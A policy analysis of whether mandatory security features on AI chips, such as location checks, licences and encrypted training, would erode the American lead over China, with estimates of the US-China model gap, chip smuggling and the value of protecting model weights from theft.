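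In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 known software flaws, it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 was probably close to the frontier in some kinds of coding and much further behind in difficult cyber work.

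Many of the 2026 figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI has also released one, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed. The figures therefore don't directly compare China with the United States, though people often read them that way. The lag of open-weight models would overstate China's lag if China's best model were closed, and understate it if the best open-weight model were American.

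For instance, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The shorter lag suggests that closed models had recently advanced quickly, and the lag could have shrunk without any open-weight model getting closer in score. By contrast, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, are both based on models that happen to be Chinese.

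| Comparison | Models and tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many tasks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Tveit Ihle, before June 2026 | Chinese and American models, many tasks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, several fields | About 6 months, from release dates |
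| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |

A reasonable estimate of the American lead across a broad range of tasks in mid-2026 is six to eight months. Epoch AI's longer record, in which the gap averaged seven months, supports this estimate. All of these comparisons use models that developers let outsiders test, so they leave out any that either country's labs keep to themselves. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecast a possible nine-month gap as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation, which is training a model on another model's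 answers.

### Use in the economy and the armed forces

A country with the best models gains little if few people use them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a nation's wealth and power depend more on using new technology across its economy than on developing it first. In one of his cases, from around 1900, Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but American manufacturers adopted machine-based production more widely, and the American economy became the largest.

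This kind of falling behind is harder to measure. Surveys of companies that use AI may count one that tried a chatbot once the same as one that rebuilt its factory around AI. The Decoder notes that businesses have no reliable way to measure what they get back from AI. Armed forces publish even less, and the number of contracts they sign is weak evidence of whether soldiers use the software.

Overhead would affect use mainly through price. If chips made up 30 per cent of the cost of an AI service, a 5 per cent overhead would raise the total cost by about 1.6 per cent. Customers already see much larger price differences. Hindustan Times reports that GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much as Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time.

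Losing access reduces use far more than a slightly higher price does. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone in response. A licence system that could stop chips would add another way for users to lose access, and an hour without service might worry a hospital or an army more than any overhead would.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that companies across the American economy already widely use open-weight Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The committee considers this a dangerous dependence and compares it with Huawei's telephone network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. By Ding's standard, a cheap Chinese model that helps an American factory could strengthen the United States,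 at least until someone exploited the dependence.

A mandate on Western chips would not make Chinese models relatively cheaper in the United States. An American company that downloads GLM-5.2 will probably run it on Nvidia chips, so the mandate would add overhead to it just as it would to an American model. Chinese models would gain a price advantage only where they ran on Chinese chips.

### World markets

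Nvidia and its allies usually mean falling behind in sales. According to the Internet Governance Project, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks American leadership comes from being central to the world's chip supply chain. The Trump administration took a similar position in its July 2025 executive order on exporting American AI technology. Analysts can measure this kind of leadership by revenue, chips shipped or, for free models, downloads and how much companies use them for work.

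The Internet Governance Project also cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that American export controls since 2010 cut the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion and that of the Chinese targets by $18 billion. It concludes that the controls hurt the United States more. They did hurt American shareholders more, but share prices do not show how the controls affected either country's ability to train models.

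Overhead alone would have a modest effect on chip sales. A chip with a 5 per cent overhead does 95 per cent as much work, so Nvidia could offer the same performance per dollar by cutting the price by 5 per cent. At the margins it reported in July 2026, it would keep about 74 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs instead of 75. Distrust remains the larger danger to sales, and a price cut would not reduce it.

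### Turning overhead into time

The figures for overhead are shares of computing power, and the lead in models is a number of months. To compare them, suppose a developer's computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and a feature takes a share *h* of it. The developer then has only (1 − *h*) of what it would have had. It gets back to the missing level once growth has made up the difference, after a delay of *d* years:

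(1 − *h*) × *g*^*d* = 1, so *d* = −ln(1 − *h*) ÷ ln *g*

With *g* = 5, an overhead of 1 per cent delays a developer by about 2 days, 5 per cent by 12 days and 20 per cent by 51 days. At 5 per cent, the developer reaches each level of computing power 12 days later than it would have without the overhead. The delay does not grow from year to year as long as the overhead and the growth rate stay the same.

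By the same equation, an overhead of *h* = 1 − *g*^−*d* would use up a lead of *d* years. With *g* = 5, it would take an overhead of about 41.5 per cent to use up a four-month lead, and about 61 per cent to use up a seven-month lead.

A *g* of five is on the high side. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that the world's total tripled in 2025. The slower the growth, the longer it takes to make up for each lost chip.

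| | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4.2 | *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from 1% overhead | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| Delay from 5% overhead | 17 days | 13 days | 12 days |
| Delay from 20% overhead | 74 days | 57 days | 51 days |
| Overhead that uses up a 4-month lead | 30.7% | 38.0% | 41.5% |
| Overhead that uses up a 7-month lead | 47.3% | 56.7% | 60.9% |

At *g* = 5, a location check with an overhead of 0.006 per cent would delay the West by about 20 minutes. Encrypted training on eight chips, with an overhead of 10 to 12 per cent, would delay it by three and a half to just over four weeks. The invented example of training across many servers, with an overhead of 27 per cent, would delay it by about ten weeks. Only the worst results would erase the lead. A loss of 67 per cent, as in the early imitation of confidential training on four chips, would mean a delay of more than eight months, though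 Nvidia's own encryption did far better.

A 12-day delay would be too small to detect in benchmark scores. If scores on Epoch's index rise 14 points a year, 12 days amounts to less than half a point, while the uncertainty range for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is almost 8 points wide. Even if critics were right that a 5 per cent overhead had set back American AI, nobody could confirm it from test scores.

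If the lead is only a couple of weeks, an overhead of 6 per cent would be enough to use it up. Anyone who accepts Fedasiuk's view of Kimi K3 should therefore worry much more about a universal mandate with encrypted training than someone who accepts CAISI's figures. A location check would be harmless whichever of them is right.

### Where the formula could mislead

#### Progress without more computing power

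If AI progress depended only on computing power, China would need almost two years to reach the present level of everyone else, given that it has about a twentieth of the world's total and assuming *g* = 5. Its models are only months behind, and there are several likely reasons. Epoch AI points out that the top labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so a Chinese lab only has to compete with one American lab, not with all of America's data centres. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and have found ways to train good models with less computing. They copy American models too, and the House committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from them.

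Better methods would shorten the delay. Suppose they made each chip three times as useful every year while computing power grew fivefold. The combined effect would equal 15-fold annual growth in computing power, and a 5 per cent overhead would cause a delay of 7 days instead of 12. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also use chips. If the overhead slowed the experiments too, some of the saved days would be lost.

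Copying could also protect part of the American lead, because a Chinese lab that trains on an American model's answers has to wait for that model to come out. If the American model came out 12 days late, the Chinese one might be a few days late too, so the gap between them would shrink by less than 12 days.

#### Electricity

Some American developers may run short of electricity before they run short of chips. They could not then make up for overhead by buying 5.3 per cent more chips, because they would lack the power to run them. An electricity shortage would also slow growth, making the delays in the table longer.

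Epoch estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Better hardware therefore gave it about a third more computing for the same electricity each year. If a developer could get no new electricity and had only that hardware improvement to rely on, *g* would be 1.33. A 5 per cent overhead would then set the developer back 65 days, and a 20 per cent overhead more than nine months, which is longer than most estimates of the lead.

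That is an extreme case, since American companies are still building power stations and data centres. If growth merely slowed to a doubling each year, the 5 per cent overhead would cause a 27-day delay. A chip waiting for encrypted data also probably uses less electricity than one doing arithmetic, so a data centre at its power limit might be able to run a few more chips.

China has plenty of electricity, but that helps less while it lacks the chips to use it. McGuire expects Huawei's chip production to fall further behind Chinese demand. If Chinese chips became plentiful while American power stayed scarce, however, the overhead of governing Western chips would hurt the West most when China was catching up fastest.

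#### Features on part of the fleet

If a Western developer had 30 per cent of its chips abroad, an export-only law with a 5 per cent overhead would reduce the developer's total computing power by 1.5 per cent, a delay of about 3 days at *g* = 5. The developer could lose even less by training new models at home and using the foreign chips to serve customers.

A universal mandate that applied only to new chips would take effect gradually. With fivefold annual growth, chips installed after the deadline would provide 55 per cent of the total after six months and 80 per cent after a year. A 5 per cent overhead would cause a delay of about 6 days at six months and 9 days at one year.

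Developers can also choose which work loses computing power. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch. If a company with an even split lost 5 per cent of its computing power but kept its research at full speed, it would have to shift chips from serving users to research, cutting its capacity to serve users by 10 per cent. Its models would still arrive on time, but customers would face higher prices or longer waits, which would not show up in a measure of the lead in models.

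#### AI that helps with research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models speed up their own research, The Decoder reports. A weaker model might therefore slow research and put the next model even further behind. If each lost day caused another half-day of delay at the next stage, and that half-day added a quarter-day at the stage after, the 12 days would eventually become 24 (12 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). Nobody has measured the actual fraction. If it were as high as nine-tenths, 12 days would become 120, and a small overhead could use up more than half of a seven-month lead.

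A delay of the same length would also matter more if AI research sped up. At the present pace, twelve days of progress amounts to half a point on Epoch's index. At ten times that pace, it would amount to almost 5 points, more than half the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. This is the strongest objection to treating overhead as trivial, although the same speedup would also make China's existing lag of several months matter more.

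### Whether the race has a finish line

Whether 12 days matter depends on what the leader gains by being first. Axios compares the stakes of the AI race to those of the nuclear bomb. The Internet Governance Project says the Biden administration's chip policy rests on the same idea, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is close and the first country to build it will have supreme power. The leader's AI might improve itself so fast that no rival could catch up, or it might disable a rival's computers before the rival had a comparable system.

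If there is such a threshold, overhead matters when it changes who gets there first. Suppose the West's lead at that moment follows a bell curve, with a two-thirds chance of being within four months of its average. The table shows the chance that China arrives first, using the delays for *g* = 5.

| Average Western lead | No overhead | 5% overhead (12 days) | 20% overhead (51 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
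| 7 months | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 1 month | 40% | 44% | 57% |

If losing the race would be a catastrophe, one extra percentage point in the chance of losing matters a lot, so someone who believes in the threshold can reasonably object even to a 5 per cent overhead. In a close race, a 20 per cent overhead would make China the favourite. But these estimates use an invented spread of four months and assume that the threshold is sharp. If the winner needed a year to turn its new model into weapons or factories, reaching the threshold 12 days earlier would give it very little advantage.

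The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea of a race with a "defined finish line", citing Ding's book and work by Milton Mueller, one of the project's founders. It expects AI to improve gradually and each country to put the improvements to use at its own pace. It also finds it hard to imagine that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a war between the United States and China. It points to the war in Iran, where the United States had better technology but could not make the government surrender.

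Ding's history is strong evidence about technologies such as machine tools, which factories took decades to adopt. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might do its own research, because there is no earlier case to study. The Iranian comparison is weaker still, because it shows that a state can survive against better weapons, while people who fear a threshold expect an advantage much larger than better missiles. However, nobody has shown that a self-improving AI would gain a permanent lead rather than run short of chips, electricity or useful experiments.

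AI may also cross a series of smaller thresholds, each giving the leader a temporary advantage. Four closed models had completed the simulated attack on a company network before Kimi K3 managed it in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so completing the attack does not prove that a model could break into a real bank. But if American developers build a model that can do so seven months before Chinese developers do, American companies have seven months to use it to find and repair weaknesses. A 12-day delay would shorten that period by about 6 per cent, and a 51-day delay by almost a quarter. Defenders would notice the longer delay, and might notice the shorter one if the last few repairs were the hardest.

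These views of the race support different parts of the handicap objection. Someone who believes in a single threshold should care most about overhead in frontier training and delays to new chips, and very little about market share in Malaysia. Someone who agrees with Ding should care about features that make AI unreliable or hard to obtain, since a model that arrives 12 days late will make little difference over decades of use. Huang has called the comparison of chips with nuclear bombs "lousy", so he cannot easily argue that a delay of days could lose the race permanently. His case against a mandate has to rest on sales and trust, which the delay formula does not measure.

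## Gains that offset the cost

A chip feature that delays the West by 12 days can still widen the West's lead if it delays China by 13. The clearest example is a feature that prevents smuggling, because keeping chips out of China reduces only China's computing power.

### How much overhead the West could accept

Call the West's total computing power *W* and China's *C*. Part of China's total, *S*, comes from Western chips that smugglers have diverted there. A feature uses up a share *h* of the West's computing power and prevents a share *p* of the diversion. The West keeps *W*(1 − *h*) and China keeps *C* − *pS*, so the ratio between them moves in the West's favour whenever:

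*h* < *pS* ÷ *C*

If diverted chips supply 10 per cent of China's computing power and a feature stops half of them, China loses 5 per cent of its computing power (0.5 × 0.10). The West then gains relative to China if the feature's overhead is below 5 per cent, even though the West has less computing power than before.

The overhead here is an average over all Western chips, so a feature on exported chips alone raises it less. The condition also covers only computing power, not lost sales or new security flaws, so a feature could meet it and still be a bad idea.

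### Estimates of diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of *S*: the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates to get this figure. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100s' worth of chips, and is scaled up to account for undetected cases. The second is based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells.

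Scaling up from detected diversion to total diversion is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted computing power, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It bases these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang says Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployed GPUs, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found outside China, the alleged total would fall by about 40 per cent.

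ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower figure for *S*, the equivalent of 452,000 H100s, with a range of 193,500 to 1.345 million. Its estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, which shows how much a single investigation can change the estimate.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips that year, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers.

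Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Large-scale smuggling would leave a gap like this, though two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, could trace only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through individual records, but says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

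The value of *C* depends on whether it includes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes them and estimates 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million; about 1 million of the 2.8 million are rented. Epoch AI leaves rentals out, and its figures imply nearly 1.9 million. In the table, the low and high rows change only *S* and keep China's other computing power at its central estimate.

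| Estimate | *S* | *C* | *S* ÷ *C* | Break-even overhead if *p* = 50% | Break-even overhead if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Epoch AI, central | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 18% | 3.5% |
| Epoch AI, high | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 29% | 5.7% |
| ChinaTalk, low | 193,500 | 2.6 million | 7% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| ChinaTalk, central | 452,000 | 2.8 million | 16% | 8% | 1.6% |
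| ChinaTalk, high | 1.345 million | 3.7 million | 36% | 18% | 3.6% |

Rented chips belong in *C*, because Chinese developers can use them to build and serve models. Combining Epoch AI's figure for smuggling with ChinaTalk's figures for everything else gives about 22 per cent, so a fifth is a reasonable working estimate. By Epoch AI's count, the alleged smuggling cases alone equal about a quarter of what China had made itself or imported legally, though Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with China's existing capacity. The gain from stopping smuggling will shrink as China's own production grows. TrendForce (2026) expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market in 2026.

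### How much smuggling a feature would stop

A location check prevents diversion mainly by giving officials a reason to refuse a buyer's next order, so it works best against repeat buyers. If a smuggler planned eight equal shipments and the check exposed the scheme after the second, refusing the other six would prevent three-quarters of the diversion. The Supermicro case appears to fit this pattern, since prosecutors allege that the scheme grew over time.

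An export-only check would miss chips that smugglers buy inside the United States and secretly ship abroad. Those chips would have the feature only if Nvidia had built it into every chip it sold.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that officials cannot treat a missing signal from a chip as proof of diversion, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Officials could ask the owner to switch the chip on by a certain date, but the delay would also help a smuggler.

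Chinese buyers would also look for substitutes. If half of those who lost smuggled chips rented the same amount of computing power abroad, a *p* of 50 per cent would effectively be 25 per cent. Smugglers might turn to high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips and which a location check on Nvidia's chips would not track. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

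The gain would take time to build up, because a new rule would not affect chips already in China. Suppose China's computing power doubles every year and a fifth of each year's increase comes from smuggled chips. A check that stopped half of the smuggling would leave China with 5 per cent less computing power than it would otherwise have had after one year, and 7.5 per cent less after two.

Even so, a location check would need to stop very few diverted chips to make up for its computing overhead. If *S* is a fifth of *C*, a check with an overhead of 0.006 per cent breaks even by stopping about one in every 3,300 diverted chips. Whether the check drives away Nvidia's foreign customers matters much more.

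Licences would need to stop more diversion. At an overhead of 0.5 per cent, they would have to stop one diverted chip in 40, which seems achievable because a chip without a valid licence stops working wherever it is. But if adding the circuits delayed a new chip by three months and left developers with 8 per cent less computing power, licences would have to stop about 40 per cent of diversion to offset the loss at that point.

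During a shortage, Nvidia can also sell Western customers the chips that smugglers fail to get, which raises *W*. With Epoch AI's central estimate and half of the diversion stopped, these sales would raise the break-even overhead from about 18 per cent to about 19 per cent.

### Protecting model weights

China could also catch up by stealing a finished model. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

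Confidential computing and attestation can make these files much less useful to a thief:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. A machine that needs the weights sends the server signed statements identifying its chips and the software they have loaded.
3. The server checks the signatures and compares the software with an approved list.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the protected part of the machine, which decrypts the weights there.

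A technician who steals a disk gets only encrypted files. If an administrator at a cloud company replaces the approved program with one that copies the weights, the machine fails the check in step 3 and never receives the key.

A successful theft could reduce the West's lead far more than a modest overhead would. A 5 per cent overhead delays American developers by about 12 days, while a Chinese lab that stole the best American model could wipe out a lead of six to eight months at once. The lab could then keep improving the stolen model. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) suggests that retraining an existing model may be easier than training a powerful one from scratch. However, the lab would still need chips to run the model, and the stolen files would not contain everything it needed to know to build the next one.

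For a rough comparison, suppose a theft at first erases a seven-month lead, and the damage fades steadily to nothing over a year. The average loss over that year is three and a half months. Encrypted training with an overhead of 10 to 12 per cent would delay American developers by 24 to 29 days throughout the year. To be worth that delay, it would have to lower the year's chance of theft by 22 to 27 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, and a reduction that large is impossible if the initial chance was below 20 per cent.

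Protecting only the machines that answer users' requests would be less of a burden. A skilled team can keep the overhead to a few per cent, and it would reduce the capacity to serve customers rather than the capacity for training. These machines are also a natural place to start, because developers may put copies of a finished model in many data centres, including some that other companies run. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and could still steal it during training.

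Several other routes would stay open:

- An employee who controls the approved list could add a program that copies the weights out.
- An attacker could exploit a bug in a program that is already on the list.
- Researchers often load weights into experimental software, and a developer that exempted them to save time would leave those copies unprotected.
- A spy with physical access might extract secrets from the chip itself.
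- A rival can pay for ordinary access and train its own model on the answers (distillation), without touching the weights at all.

The case for a mandate also depends on what developers would do without one. They have a strong commercial reason to protect their models, and Nvidia already sells the necessary feature. They can also use defences that don't depend on the chip. For example, if a data centre let out no more than 10 gigabytes of unexplained data a day, a hacker would need 200 days to remove 2 terabytes. Only the protection a mandate adds should count in its favour. That could still be substantial, because a theft would harm the whole country, while developers deciding how much to spend on security consider mainly their own losses.

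### Whether verified chips would win easier export licences

The Chip Security Act offers chipmakers very little in return for the checks. Under Huizenga's June 2026 text, the Secretary of Commerce must send Congress a report within 210 days, including "any recommendations" for more flexible export controls on chips with security mechanisms, so the Secretary could recommend nothing. The text also calls for incentives to help the industry adopt the mechanisms but doesn't specify them. It does not require the Commerce Department to approve more licences or decide on them faster.

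According to the copy in AGORA, the original bill gave the Secretary up to two years to recommend more flexibility, and only for chips that met further requirements developed after a study. The June text at least moves the question earlier, calling for recommendations on the basic mechanisms in the first year.

Supporters hope for much more, including safer sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. CSIS criticises the mandate but proposes a voluntary version, in which trusted companies that agree to checks would get American technology under streamlined conditions.

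The government's record gives companies limited encouragement to offer chip tracking in exchange for export licences, since a company that can get a licence without tracking has no need to offer it. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved buyers in China. The condition Trump advertised was a 25 per cent payment to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). AI Frontiers found that most of the export deals announced by then were simple hardware sales, often with no public conditions to address security concerns.

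By November 2026 the Commerce Department was tightening the rules. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. A location check can't show whom a data centre serves. Eastland mentions no easier treatment for tracked chips under the new rule, though the department could still favour them in individual decisions.

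Congress may limit how generously the department can grant licences. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The House bill that Roll Call describes would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution.

Location checks are most likely to lead to more export approvals in countries where officials worry about smuggling and little else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies apply to export 100,000 chips and the department refuses 40 per cent of them. If it refuses half of those because of smuggling, and would approve a quarter of that half with a location check, companies can export another 5,000 chips. Each of these conditions reduces the number of additional exports.

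Nvidia offers a more definite reward. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia that enrol in Fleet Intelligence can become official partners, which Tom's Hardware says brings preferred access to scarce chips. That gives them good reason to accept tracking, but it doesn't compensate Nvidia for the cost of a mandate.

Easier licences could also undo part of the gain from reduced smuggling. AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese developers will be the largest non-American customers for chips that other countries rent out. If a check kept 100,000 chips from smugglers but led to approval for another 200,000 abroad, and Chinese developers rented a third of those, they would recover two-thirds of what they had lost. American developers could also get fewer chips, because they compete with foreign buyers for the same supply.

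### Which chips need the features

Each gain comes from a particular feature on particular chips, so a gain from one feature cannot justify the drawbacks of another. Confidential computing, for example, does nothing to stop smuggling, because whoever has a smuggled chip can leave confidential mode off.

| Gain | Feature needed | Where it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less smuggling | Location checks or licences | Exported chips; chips at home too, to catch those smuggled straight out of the United States |
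| Safer model weights | Confidential computing with attestation | Every machine that handles the weights, at home or abroad |
| Easier licences where officials fear smuggling | Location checks | Exported chips |
| Easier licences where officials fear Chinese renters | Workload verification or strict customer checks | Exported chips |

Most of the gain from reduced smuggling is therefore available without slowing any chips in American data centres. Protecting model weights would require measures in those data centres too, because American developers do much of their training at home and a thief would look for the least protected copy. Anyone who wants to require encrypted training in the United States has to show that it would prevent enough theft to justify its own overhead, regardless of how many smugglers location checks catch abroad.
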